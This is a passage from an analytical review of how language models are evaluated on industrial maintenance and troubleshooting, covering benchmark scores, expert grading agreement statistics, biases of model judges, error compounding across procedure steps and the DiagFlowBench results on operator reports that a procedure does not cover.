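| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.6% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72.7% | 75.9% |

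A company that read about the 70.6% and then installed the latest Claude Sonnet would have got a model that scored 6 points lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro when the scores were averaged by equipment type, but lower when they were averaged by question.

De Silva and colleagues attribute the decline from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.6 to training that concentrates on general science. The settings of the test may also have played a part. They limited each reply to 4,096 tokens, and a model that reasons at length can use up that allowance before it gives an answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 30.4% with four options, not far above guessing, and 32.8% with ten. More options shouldn't make a test easier, so its scores probably reflect a problem with collecting its answers. (The paper's abstract says that every model lost accuracy with ten options, but this one gained.)

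Scores for what seem to be the same models also vary within the paper. Llama 3.1 8B scores 38.7% in the main table but 48.6% at the start of the training experiment. For Qwen3-8B, the figures are 46.2% and 61.6%. Different prompts, reasoning settings or question sets could explain these gaps, which are larger than those between most neighbouring models in the ranking.

The truck team tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and the Cessna team tested GPT-4.1, so a difference between their results could come from the model, the test or the settings. Running the same model version with the same settings on both tests would help separate these causes. Researchers also need to report the full version name, because "Claude Sonnet" could mean any of three models in the table.

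No DiagnosticIQ scores seem to have been published for the successors of Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1. The closest recent evidence is from *IndustrialKnowEval* (November 2026), a benchmark that tested the industrial knowledge of 18 models without manuals or other tools. Newer and larger models scored higher, but the same types of task were hardest for all 18. Current models would therefore probably score above 73.6% on DiagnosticIQ, but a higher score on the ordinary questions wouldn't show whether they can detect reversed readings.

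## Maintenance advice graded by engineers

An engineer who reads a model's answer can judge things that multiple-choice scoring does not measure, such as whether the reasoning makes physical sense and whether the advice is safe to follow. In 2023, Lukens and Ali proposed a way to grade such answers in *Evaluating the Performance of ChatGPT in the Automation of Maintenance Recommendations* and tried it on ChatGPT and Google's Bard. (Lukens later led the truck study.) Both models are long out of date, but much the same grading problems appear in later studies.

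### A rubric for soundness and safety

The models were tested on two exams. One had 76 multiple-choice questions adapted from a textbook that maintenance professionals use to prepare for certification. The other had 63 questions and came from GE Vernova, which sells equipment-monitoring software and uses the exam to test new specialists for its monitoring centre. Every prompt ended with "Why?" to elicit an explanation, and the graders then answered a list of questions about each response.

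| Category | What the graders decided |
|---|---|
| Overall score | Is the answer correct? |
| Accuracy | Does the response identify the concept, answer correctly, give specifics and make physical sense? |
| Bookkeeping | Does it hallucinate or bring in an unrelated concept? |
| Concordance | Is the explanation free of contradictions? |
| Insight | How specific is it, does it define a term, and does it show knowledge beyond the question? |
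| Recommendations only | Can a person follow the instructions, and are they free of safety issues? |

For many of these questions, the graders could also answer "partially". Lukens and Ali calculated those scores twice, counting "partially" once as a yes and once as a no, because a partly correct answer about a physical system may simply be wrong.

ChatGPT got 72% on the textbook exam and Bard 64%, both above the assumed pass mark of 60%. On GE Vernova's exam, ChatGPT got 43 of the 63 questions right (68%) and Bard 35 (56%), well short of the 80% the company requires. Hallucination rates were much lower than error rates. ChatGPT got 28% of the textbook questions wrong, but the graders marked only 5% to 8% of its responses as hallucinated. The rubric doesn't define hallucination, so a wrong answer apparently didn't count as one unless the graders thought the model had made something up.

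Some errors would sound reasonable to anyone but a specialist. For example, SAC and DLE are two types of combustion system used in combustion turbines. When asked what the terms mean, Bard replied that they stand for "Shaft Alignment Check" and "Drive End Level" and explained why each matters.

Other answers were hard even for specialists to mark. When asked whether vibration monitoring can detect uniform wear on an impeller, the rotating part of a pump, ChatGPT answered no and Bard answered yes. Lukens and Ali considered ChatGPT right in theory but added that vibration can reveal wear in practice, though it isn't the ideal method. Two competent engineers could easily mark these answers differently.

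Lukens and Ali graded the textbook exam themselves, and four GE Vernova specialists, each with at least 25 years' experience, graded the other exam. The final scores were a consensus, and the paper doesn't report how often the graders disagreed before reaching it.

Lukens and Ali applied the safety question only to a third test, in which they asked ChatGPT, in three different wordings, for advice on a sudden change in vibration at a compressor bearing on a gas turbine. Only one of the three answers began with safety procedures, such as locking out the machine so that nobody can start it during the work. They concluded that the advice was usually too cautious but could still contain safety risks. One problem is not enough to estimate how often that happens. The rubric is also unclear about omissions, because an answer that never mentions locking out the turbine might still "not contain safety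 issues".

### An engineer and a model judge on 24 faults

A year later, Lukens, McCabe and colleagues had a model do most of the grading in *Large Language Model Agents as Prognostics and Health Management Copilots*. They took 394 past equipment faults from GE Vernova's marketing website and used 294 as test cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo received the sensor warning for each case and wrote ten steps for finding the cause. The same model, in a separate role as judge, then received the true cause and marked which steps would reveal it.

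According to the judge, the plans would find 94.0% of the causes, or 96.0% if the model could consult similar past cases. An expert checked 20 of the plans, which covered 24 causes. The judge had found that these plans would reveal 23 of the causes (95.8%), but the expert accepted only 17 (70.8%). The judge and the expert agreed only 25% of the time on which step would reveal the cause.

The judge scored this sample 25 points higher than the expert did. That gap is much larger than the 2-point gain from consulting past cases, so the gain might come from the judge's leniency rather than from better plans. The expert's figure is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval would run from about 51% to 85% even if the 24 causes were unrelated, and 12 causes each appear twice among them.

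Some of the disagreement about steps may be a matter of interpretation. In one case, a bearing had overheated because it was misaligned, and the judge credited step 5, an inspection of the bearings. Step 4 was a vibration analysis, which can also reveal misalignment, so an engineer could reasonably have chosen step 4 instead.

A model had built the answer key by extracting causes from the website's text, and it sometimes listed symptoms as causes. The experts checked ten random cases with two listed causes and found that three had the right labels and seven had extra ones. Those ten were 7% of such cases, so about 130 went unchecked.

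One of the paper's authors, who worked at GE Vernova, did most of the expert grading. Another author reviewed those assessments, which is not the same as grading the plans independently. According to the paper, the effort of manual review limited what the team could study. In the truck study, Lukens and colleagues called expert validation "prohibitively time and resource intensive".

### Five experts and 27 explanations

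Two years later, De Silva and colleagues had five experts rate 27 explanations that a Mistral model gave for its answers in DiagnosticIQ. The experts scored each explanation from 0 to 10, considering whether it cited the right principles and whether a technician would reason that way.

A multiple-choice mark can hide faulty reasoning. One explanation supported the expected answer to the pump question by treating the motor drive's steady output as a sign of normal operation. The expert considered that steady output the fault itself and gave the explanation 2 out of 10, though the answer would have received full marks under the answer key.

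Most ratings were much higher. The paper reports that 85% of paired ratings agreed at a favourable threshold, but that the weighted kappa between pairs of experts was only 0.22 to 0.28. Both figures can be correct because a high percentage agreement can arise largely by chance.

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa compares the agreement between two graders with the agreement they would reach by chance:

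κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the graders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each kept their own total for each mark but assigned the marks at random. Suppose two engineers each mark 5 of 100 procedures as dangerous, but only one procedure appears in both sets of five.

| | Second engineer: dangerous | Second engineer: safe |
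|---|---|---|
| First engineer: dangerous | 1 | 4 |
| First engineer: safe | 4 | 91 |

They agree on 92 procedures, so *p*ₒ is 0.92. By chance, both would mark a procedure dangerous 0.05 × 0.05 of the time and safe 0.95 × 0.95 of the time, which gives a *p*ₑ of 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16.

Nearly all of the 92% agreement comes from the 91 procedures that neither engineer flagged as dangerous. Two engineers who never flagged anything would agree 100% of the time. On the nine procedures that at least one of the actual engineers flagged, the two agreed only once.

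The 92% also says very little about how many procedures are dangerous. If the eight disputed flags are false alarms, there may be only one. If every flag is right, there are at least nine, and probably more. The second engineer caught only one of the first engineer's five, which suggests a catch rate of about 20%. Five catches at that rate would mean about 25 dangerous procedures, assuming that the engineers miss things independently. (An estimate based on a single shared catch is extremely rough.)

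A similar gap appears in real data. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three experts answered 336 multiple-choice questions about research papers, and at least two of them agreed on 92%. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works with more than two graders, was only 0.34. Agreement between two out of three is also easy to reach, and on a yes-or-no question it is guaranteed. Alpha was low for written procedures too. In *How2Everything*, three non-expert annotators looked for critical failures in 200 how-to procedures, and their initial alpha was 0.273.

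Kappa also has a weakness, since it depends on how common the dangerous procedures are. Suppose two graders make independent mistakes, and each catches 90% of dangerous procedures and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones.

| Share of procedures that are dangerous | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 0.72 |
| 2% | 90% | 0.23 |

The graders are equally skilled in both rows. When dangerous errors are rare, most of their flags are false alarms, and they seldom raise the same false alarm. A low kappa on rare errors therefore doesn't prove that the graders are poor, and kappas from test sets with different error rates aren't comparable. Publishing all four counts, as in the table for the two engineers, avoids both problems.

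### What the DiagnosticIQ ratings support

The agreement among De Silva and colleagues' experts may be little better than chance. The paper's appendix, whose figures differ slightly from those in the main text, gives about 85% agreement by annotator and 75% by pair at a threshold of 8. If the 85% is the share of individual ratings that were 8 or higher, two experts giving such ratings at random at that rate would agree 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), almost exactly the reported 75%.

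The weighted kappa used here weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. The result of 0.22 to 0.28 suggests that the experts agreed somewhat about which explanations were better. De Silva and colleagues call this "moderate" agreement, although they call a kappa of 0.40 among the nine practitioners "fair".

The paper attributes the spread largely to one outlying expert and says the other four agreed much more closely. But six of the ten pairs exclude the outlier, and some of those should have scored well above 0.28 if the four experts agreed closely. The paper also gives a more convincing reason, which is that the experts had different expectations about how detailed an explanation should be, and clearer instructions could fix that.

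### Preferring an answer and checking it

A grader with the manual open can see that a model's torque of 52 N·m for the filter bowl is wrong, because the manual specifies 25 N·m. Without the manual, the grader has to judge whether 52 N·m is plausible for that kind of pump. A grader who only picks the better of two answers doesn't have to decide whether either is correct, and will choose the better-written one if both leave out the bleed valve.

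Nieminen (2025) collected preferences of this kind at the aircraft maker Saab for *Expert in the Loop*, a master's thesis at the University of Gothenburg. Nieminen trained a small Mistral model on Saab's maintenance texts, mainly to rewrite engineers' documents in Simplified Technical English. The aerospace industry developed this restricted form of English, which uses approved words and short sentences, to prevent misunderstandings. Six technical writers then ranked outputs from the trained and original models along with a human-edited or published text, without knowing which was which.

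The engineers preferred the trained model to the original in 45 of 66 comparisons, or 68%. The result varied with what Nieminen asked them to consider.

| Criterion | Trained model preferred to original |
|---|---|
| None given | 12 of 12 |
| Simplified Technical English | 13 of 18 |
| Helpfulness | 7 of 12 |
| General accuracy | 10 of 18 |
| Format | 3 of 6 |

(The thesis doesn't report the first row, but it follows from the total and the other rows.)

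On accuracy, 10 of 18 is close to chance. Much of the 68% seems to reflect better compliance with the writing standard, which is useful to Saab but doesn't make a procedure correct. One writer who preferred the trained model commented that its text had lost some of the original's meaning but that its English was good. When writers preferred the original model, they noticed that the trained one had dropped a section on recommended torque values in one text and a "security step" in another. The latter was probably a safety step, since Swedish uses the same word for safety and security.

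The writers ranked the trained model's text first 30 times and the human text 25 times. This doesn't show that the model writes safer procedures than Saab's staff, because the writers marked the human texts down for things like inconsistent phrasing and spelling mistakes, and Nieminen's data preparation had removed some of the formatting. Saab also doesn't require its technical writers to have a technical background, so they may be better judges of the English than of the maintenance.

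The six writers agreed fairly well on the four examples they all ranked, with a Kendall's W of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. This score measures only agreement on the order of three texts, so it could be high even if all three contained the same dangerous error.

### Errors that experts miss

Some of the clearest recent evidence on missed errors comes from medicine, where doctors already review model-drafted text. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the participants didn't adequately address the errors. If that range is for individual errors, 65% to 75% of the physicians failed to adequately address each one. The physicians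 were simulating everyday work, so graders whose only task is to find errors would probably do better.

Human review can still remove many errors. *For the record*, a 2026 review of research on automated clinical notes, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after clinicians edited speech-recognition notes. It adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

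*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025) reports both kinds of error in an audit of 50 drafts from a test in a hospital emergency department. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five of the six physicians removed this, and the least experienced left it in. The audit also found six omissions. When the physicians wrote the same notes by hand, they left out the same items in 21 of 36 notes. The paper takes this as a sign that the items weren't critical to safety. That may be true, but an expert who would leave an item out is also unlikely to notice when a model omits it.

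### Second graders, planted errors and checklists

Researchers can estimate how many errors their graders miss by planting known errors in the procedures, as in the experiment with the physicians. If graders catch 30% of the planted errors and find three genuine ones, the procedures probably contain about ten genuine errors. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the genuine ones.

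A second grader who can't see the first one's marks also helps, if the team has a way to settle disagreements. *PHMForge* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that monitor industrial equipment, had two specialists rate 30 of its test scenarios. Their ratings differed by at least two points on seven of the scenarios. For each of these, the specialists first reconsidered separately after seeing each other's scores, and if they still disagreed, they discussed the scenario with a third person. The team then revised or rejected the scenario. The same process could settle the eight disputed procedures in the kappa example, but it would miss any dangerous ones among the 91 that both engineers passed.

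Model judges can help decide what experts should read, with the same limitation. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an expert checked 100 claims that an automatic verifier had accepted and found five wrong. Claims on which two model judges disagreed were wrong 27.3% of the time, against 2.2% for the rest. These percentages are consistent with three errors in 11 disputed claims and two in 89 others, so the difference is large but based on few errors. Disputed claims were rare overall, and the paper's estimated overall error rate of 3.2% implies that an expert who read only those claims would miss about two-thirds of the errors.

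All five errors were small deviations from the guideline, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170. Like a wrong torque value, such an error is easy to miss unless the reader checks it against the source.

A checklist of critical steps, like the surgeons' rules for stomach bypass plans, should help most with omissions. If an engineer draws it up from the manual before anyone reads the model's output, a box will stay unticked when the output leaves out the bleed valve. Graders should also agree more often about whether an answer includes a particular step than about whether it has "safety issues". A checklist won't catch a harmful step that the model adds, such as loosening the bowl under pressure, so graders still need an open question about anything else that could hurt someone.

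## Air-conditioning engineering tasks graded by the model that wrote the answers

Expert grading is slow, so many teams use a language model instead. In March 2026, Freeman and colleagues at Trane Technologies relied almost entirely on model grading to test five prompting methods meant to reduce hallucination. OpenAI's GPT-5 both wrote and judged the answers. One method received the verdict "Better" in all 100 of its runs, but that doesn't establish that any of the answers was correct.

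### Five prompting methods

The team gave each method a single task. In each run, GPT-5 answered once from a plain prompt and once with the method. A separate call to GPT-5, at a temperature of zero, compared the two answers for accuracy, clarity and directness and rated the method's answer "Better", "Same" or "Worse". The team then revised four of the methods and ran all five another ten times.

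| Method | Task | Better | Same | Worse | Better in the retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add descriptions to the equipment data | Explain why a cooling system blows warm air | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10 of 10 (not revised) |
| Split the job among four specialised calls | Analyse a business software outage | 80 | 19 | 1 | 10 of 10 |
| Supply a glossary of acronyms | Diagnose an air-handler fault | 77 | 22 | 1 | 6 of 10 |
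| Repeat the prompt until two answers agree | Plan a software project | 75 | 18 | 7 | 10 of 10 |
| Extract the facts, then write from them | Plan the same software project | 34 | 25 | 41 | 8 of 10 |

Only the warm-air and air-handler tasks concern air conditioning.

Ten runs are too few to confirm most of the changes. Splitting the job would score 10 out of 10 about 11% of the time even if its true rate were still 80%. The gain for fact extraction is probably real, because a method with a true rate of 34% would score at least 8 out of 10 less than 1% of the time. The cause of that gain is unclear. According to the paper, the original version withheld the user's request from the writing step and the revision restored it, but the prompts in the appendix include the request in both versions.

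### A comparison that should have been close to a tie

The repetition method accidentally tests the judge. It sends the same prompt up to five times, carries nothing over between attempts, and stops when two answers in a row are similar enough. Freeman and colleagues then compare the last answer with the first. Both come from the same model and prompt, so a neutral judge should rate the first better about as often as the last. GPT-5, the judge, rated the last answer better 75 times and the first better 7 times.

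The stopping rule may slightly favor the last answer, because that answer has to resemble the one before it, while the first may be unusual. This advantage disappears whenever the first two answers agree, and it seems unlikely to produce a ratio of more than ten to one.

A more likely cause is the judge's prompt, which labels the answers "Control" and "Method". Freeman and colleagues randomized the order of the answers, a sensible precaution given that even one of the stronger judges in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped. But the labels would have moved with the answers, so randomizing the order would not have removed any effect they had. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that labels describing an answer as recent or as written by an expert shifted judges' verdicts, and that the judges' explanations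 rarely mentioned the labels. Nobody seems to have tested "Control" and "Method", so their effect here is an inference.

If the judge can rate one of two answers to the same prompt "Better" 75% of the time, the glossary and splitting the job may have contributed little to their scores of 77% and 80%. The team could check this by giving the judge two plain answers to each task and labelling one of them "Method".

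The judge didn't always follow the label, since it preferred the control 41 times when the method was fact extraction. Freeman and colleagues attribute those verdicts to the extraction step, which they say lost items named in the prompt, such as monitoring and documentation. But the prompt in their appendix asks for a "comprehensive" plan and mentions neither item. The judge may simply have preferred the plan with more in it.

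### When the data contain the diagnosis

The perfect score came on a question about why a system was blowing warm air and how the state of its compressor related to the state of a valve. The plain data list the compressor as hot and the expansion valve as jammed. The enriched data contain most of the answer, because they add that the valve is stuck closed and that this causes "high superheat and compressor overheating".

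The plain answers weren't necessarily wrong. In the paper's example, GPT-5's answer from the plain data was that the jammed valve was blocking the refrigerant. Its answer from the enriched data identified the same valve, but also named the valve's type and explained how the blockage overheats the compressor. An engineer would probably find the second answer more useful. A human reviewer who read 20 of the 100 runs agreed with the judge, but found that it penalized wordiness somewhat less than an engineer might.

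Freeman and colleagues caution against overinterpreting the 100% figure. They say it could reflect better grounding in the data, a bias toward longer answers in the judge, or a task that happened to suit the method, and that they can't distinguish between these explanations. They propose a test that limits the enriched answers to the length of the plain ones, but they didn't run it.

### Why "Better" does not mean "correct"

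Suppose a plain prompt produces an oil filter procedure that omits the bleed valve and gives a torque of 52 N·m, and a new method corrects only the torque, to 25 N·m. The new procedure is better, but it can still spray the worker with pressurized oil because the bleed valve is still missing. If this happened every time, the method would be rated "Better" in 100% of runs even though every procedure was unsafe. A method that rewrote procedures that were already perfect could score 0% "Better" even if all its answers were correct.

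A verdict of "Same" is just as uninformative, because the judge's instructions call for it when two answers are roughly equal in quality or "identically flawed". The glossary's 22 ties could therefore be 22 pairs of correct diagnoses or 22 pairs with the same mistake.

The judge also had no reference answer, and two of its three criteria concern presentation. The glossary's only "Worse" verdict went to an answer that spent too long on definitions. Freeman and colleagues write that they don't claim better verdicts mean the answers are correct. Their stated aim was consistency. This matters in a workplace, where the same fault should get the same diagnosis each time, but a model can also be consistently wrong.

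### One prompt, run 100 times

All 100 runs of a method used the same prompt, so the answers differed only because GPT-5's output is partly random. The glossary won 77 of its 100 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 84%, but that interval applies only to one air-handler fault described in one way.

Suppose a glossary helps with half of all fault reports and hurts with the other half. A test on a single report could show it helping in nearly every run or hurting in nearly every run, and more runs would only make the misleading figure more precise. The equivalent in DiagnosticIQ would be a benchmark of 100 questions about one rule. The team noticed that the results for three methods settled after about 40 runs, which suggests the remaining 60 added little.

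For about the same cost, the team could have run 100 different tasks once each. *PHMForge* is closer to that design, with 99 maintenance scenarios covering eight kinds of equipment and a protocol of three runs each. Freeman and colleagues say that claims about a whole field require, at minimum, varied tasks.

### Self-preference and shared mistakes

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) measured how much models favour their own writing. Eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference was 2.94 positions. The answers didn't show which model had written them, and adding that information reduced the bias only slightly.

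Length mattered about as much. An answer twice as long tended to rank 1.31 positions higher, even after Ansari and colleagues controlled for which model wrote it. Their physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers, so some of that preference for length may be justified.

Choosing a stronger judge doesn't reliably reduce its bias toward its own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 20 models on pairs of answers of nearly equal quality and found that the more capable models were often no fairer. Having the judge compare answers on one quality at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. The Trane prompt lists three qualities but calls for a single overall verdict.

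Ordinary self-preference can't explain the Trane results, because GPT-5 wrote both answers in every pair. The greater danger is that GPT-5 may make the same factual errors when grading as when writing. For example, it may write in a diagnosis that a certain valve fails open when it doesn't, then grade that statement as accurate.

A judge from another company reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, including models from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges of different kinds, from different vendors, made many of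 the same errors.

### What a lenient judge does to the scores

The judge in the truck study was too lenient. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) measured similar leniency in model judges that checked feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high school students. The judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

If those limits are exact, a system with true accuracy *a* would score 0.96*a* + 0.75(1 − *a*). A system that is right 60% of the time would score 88%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 94%, so a real difference of 30 points would appear as about 6.

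The same judge would be a poor safety filter. If 10 of 1,000 procedures were wrong, it would flag about 42, of which only two or three would be wrong. It would pass the other seven or eight wrong procedures.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to correct such scores. An evaluator has people label a sample of answers and uses it to estimate how often the judge accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. The evaluator then uses these rates to estimate the true accuracy from the judge's score. The rates may not carry over to another system, because a judge can be more lenient with some systems than with others, as in the truck study. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend checking each combination of model and judge against known answers.

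Running the judge again to see whether it repeats its verdicts is no substitute for this. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) points out that a judge which always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable.

### When model judges match experts

In some technical fields, model judges agree with experts about as often as experts agree with each other. In *QuArch* (2025), a benchmark on computer architecture, a Claude model matched the experts' consensus on 89.4% of written answers, and the experts agreed with each other on 90.9%. In *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, model judges decided whether each item on an expert's list appeared in an answer. The best judges' average kappa with the experts was about 0.60, and the experts' kappa with each other was 0.59.

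Narrow questions like those in *PRBench* probably help judges a great deal. Judges do worse on broader qualities. In *Vibe Patenting* (2026), a judge's overall scores for patent drafts correlated fairly well with a patent attorney's (0.72), but its scores for the strength of the patent claims barely did (0.10). In *PHMForge*, a Claude model rated test scenarios for realism, difficulty and correctness. Its agreement with specialists was 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, while the specialists' agreement with each other was 0.74 to 0.82.

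A correct reference answer also helps, especially on questions that the judge couldn't answer itself. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found that a small Qwen model with good references agreed with human graders better than GPT-4o did with model-written references. But *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often disregard a reference that contradicts what they learned in training. That is a serious weakness when grading maintenance answers. If most filter bowls take 25 N·m but the manual for this one says 15, a judge may mark 25 as correct because it is the more familiar value.

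Validating a judge on human writing may not show that it is reliable on model writing either. In *BenGER* (2026), which tested answers to German legal problems, judge and expert ratings of whether the result was correct had a correlation of 0.76 for people's answers but 0.62 for models' answers.

A model judge is probably safest for grading procedures when it works through an engineer's checklist one step at a time and has first been tested on procedures with deliberate omissions.

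### From single steps to whole procedures

Even with a perfect judge, a whole procedure is less likely to be right than a single step. If each step has a chance *p* of being right, a procedure of *n* steps has a chance *p*ⁿ of being flawless, which is 35% for ten steps that are each 90% likely to be right.

If errors are not independent, the result depends on how they are distributed among the procedures. For example, 100 procedures of ten steps each might contain 100 errors across their 1,000 steps.

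| Where the 100 errors fall | Flawless procedures |
|---|---|
| All in the same ten procedures | 90 |
| Two in each of 50 procedures | 50 |
| At random | About 35 |
| One in every procedure | 0 |

Clustering therefore increases the number of flawless procedures. Errors that pile up in one procedure leave the others alone.

Freeman and colleagues suggest that clustering can also push the share below *p*ⁿ, as when one wrong assumption early in an answer ruins the steps that depend on it. But if each step is right 90% of the time when every earlier step was right, and the first mistake ruins all the steps after it, the share of flawless ten-step procedures is still 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, because the cascade only damages procedures that already contain a mistake.

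The cascade lowers the steps' average accuracy to 59%. An evaluator who put 59% into the formula would predict that 0.5% of procedures are flawless, when the true figure is 35%.

The share of flawless procedures can fall below 35% if the model is less accurate on later steps even when the earlier ones are correct. If accuracy starts at 90% and drops by two points per step, to 72% at the tenth, only about 12% of procedures are flawless. This drop comes from lower average accuracy rather than clustering, since the average is now 81% and 0.81¹⁰ is also about 12%. The same thing happens if the 90% was measured on separate questions about single steps and the model is less accurate when it writes a whole procedure.

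### Do models get worse as they go?

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured both effects with a simple task. They gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best model in the main comparison had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

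The team then edited the record of earlier turns. With no mistakes in the record, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which reduces the share of flawless runs. Accuracy fell further when the team added mistakes to the record. This further drop makes errors cluster, but it doesn't reduce the share of flawless runs, because it only affects runs that already contain a mistake.

Models that reasoned before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes and completed far more steps. A reasoning version of GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 additions in a single turn before its success rate fell below 50%. If its errors were independent, each step would have to be right about 99.97% of the time. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar ability to sustain long calculations in a 196-step computation of MD5, a kind of checksum in which one wrong digit spoils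 the result.

So the 35% figure does not predict how current models would perform. But these tasks supply every fact the model needs, while a maintenance procedure often depends on facts that the model lacks or confuses with those for another machine. A model that confuses one pump with another may get the torque, the filter type and the bleed point all wrong at once.

### What a per-step figure tells a user

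A procedure with *n* steps and a per-step accuracy of *p* contains *n*(1 − *p*) errors on average, however the errors are distributed. At 90% accuracy, a ten-step procedure contains an average of one error.

Per-step accuracy also limits the share of flawless procedures. At 90% accuracy, that share could be anywhere from 0% to 90%, but the range narrows quickly as accuracy rises. At 99%, the 100 procedures contain ten errors in total. These affect at least one procedure and at most ten, so between 90% and 99% of the procedures are flawless, and whether the errors are independent makes little difference.

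Where the errors fall also matters. If they are all in the procedures for one model of pump, a company can withdraw those and use the rest. If every procedure has one error, a technician has to check every step of every job. The per-step figure is the same in both cases, and a misspelled part name affects it as much as a missing bleed valve.

An evaluator who has marked every step can also count the procedures with no errors and publish that number. The formula is needed only when someone has tested single steps, not complete procedures, and then nobody knows whether its assumption of independence holds.

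## Factory troubleshooting when the operator's report is not in the procedure

A model that names only steps from the manual can still name the wrong one, especially when an operator reports something the manual doesn't cover. *DiagFlowBench* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on such reports. The models rarely invented a step, but they often chose a real step that the report did not support.

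### Fifty flowcharts and paired conversations

The benchmark came out in June 2026, and the language-technology conference EMNLP later accepted the paper. The benchmark uses 50 troubleshooting flowcharts from a consumer-goods manufacturer, for jobs such as realigning conveyor belts and calibrating inspection cameras. They average 31 steps. Language models rewrote the flowcharts for a generic factory to hide the company's identity, and the company's experts confirmed that the branches still worked the same way.

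Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote what an operator might say along each path through a flowchart. It also wrote a second version of each script with the typos and shorthand of real maintenance notes. In half of the 1,676 conversations, the operator reports only things the procedure covers. The other 838 are copies in which the operator also reports things that the current step has no branch for. There are 1,654 of these uncovered reports, or about two per conversation.

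The tested model receives the whole flowchart and must name the next step after each report. The operator's lines are fixed in advance, so they don't change in response to the model's advice.

### One flowchart, turn by turn

This short flowchart is invented, but its two questions are steps from the benchmark:

1. Is the part correctly placed on the insert? If yes, go to 3. If no, go to 2.
2. Reposition the part and go back to 1.
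3. Are the correct end stops mounted? If yes, go to 5. If no, go to 4.
4. Mount the correct end stops and go to 5.
5. Restart the machine. The procedure ends here.

In the ordinary conversation, the operator reports that the part is in place, and the model should name step 3. The operator then confirms the end stops, and the model should name step 5. Once the machine is running, the procedure is over, and the model should suggest no further steps.

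In the paired conversation, the operator reports at step 1 that "the insert itself has a crack along the left side". Neither branch mentions a cracked insert. If the model recommends filling the crack with epoxy, it has invented a step, which Gil de Avalle and colleagues call fabrication. If it moves on to the end stops, it has chosen a real step that doesn't apply, which they call forced mapping. The correct response is to decline to name a step, for example by saying that the procedure doesn't cover cracks and referring the operator to an engineer. The script then returns to the original path, and the operator reports that the part is in place.

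In the formal definition, each branch from one step to the next has a label, such as "yes" or "no". A report is uncovered if it implies none of the labels on the branches leaving the current step.

By that definition, the benchmark's own example is doubtful. The operator's full report begins "The part is positioned right, but", which answers the question in step 1. A model that moved on to the end stops would be following the "yes" branch, although it should also deal with the crack. The best reply might do both, but it would fit none of the three outcomes. In another published example, the flowchart asks whether incoming parts have a burr, and the operator replies "I checked" before describing a scratch on a guide rail. Claude screened all the reports for implied branches and rejected about a fifth of them, but it evidently missed some ambiguous ones. Some answers counted as errors below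 may therefore be defensible.

### Few invented steps, many inapplicable ones

The first two columns of results are for covered reports and the ends of procedures, and the other three are for uncovered reports.

| Model | Right next step | End recognised | Invented step | Inapplicable real step | Correctly declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.0% | 83.4% | 3.0% | 15.7% | 81.3% |
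| Nemotron 3 Super | 70.3% | 86.1% | 4.1% | 22.1% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.0% | 71.8% | 2.4% | 25.6% | 72.0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 73.6% | 79.6% | 5.3% | 27.6% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 73.7% | 98.5% | 6.3% | 28.8% | 64.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 82.8% | 72.8% | 5.0% | 29.3% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 75.4% | 38.8% | 5.3% | 36.4% | 58.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 76.2% | 74.4% | 2.2% | 43.1% | 54.7% |
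| Llama 4 Scout | 79.2% | 61.6% | 8.6% | 51.9% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 5.1% | 67.4% | 27.4% |

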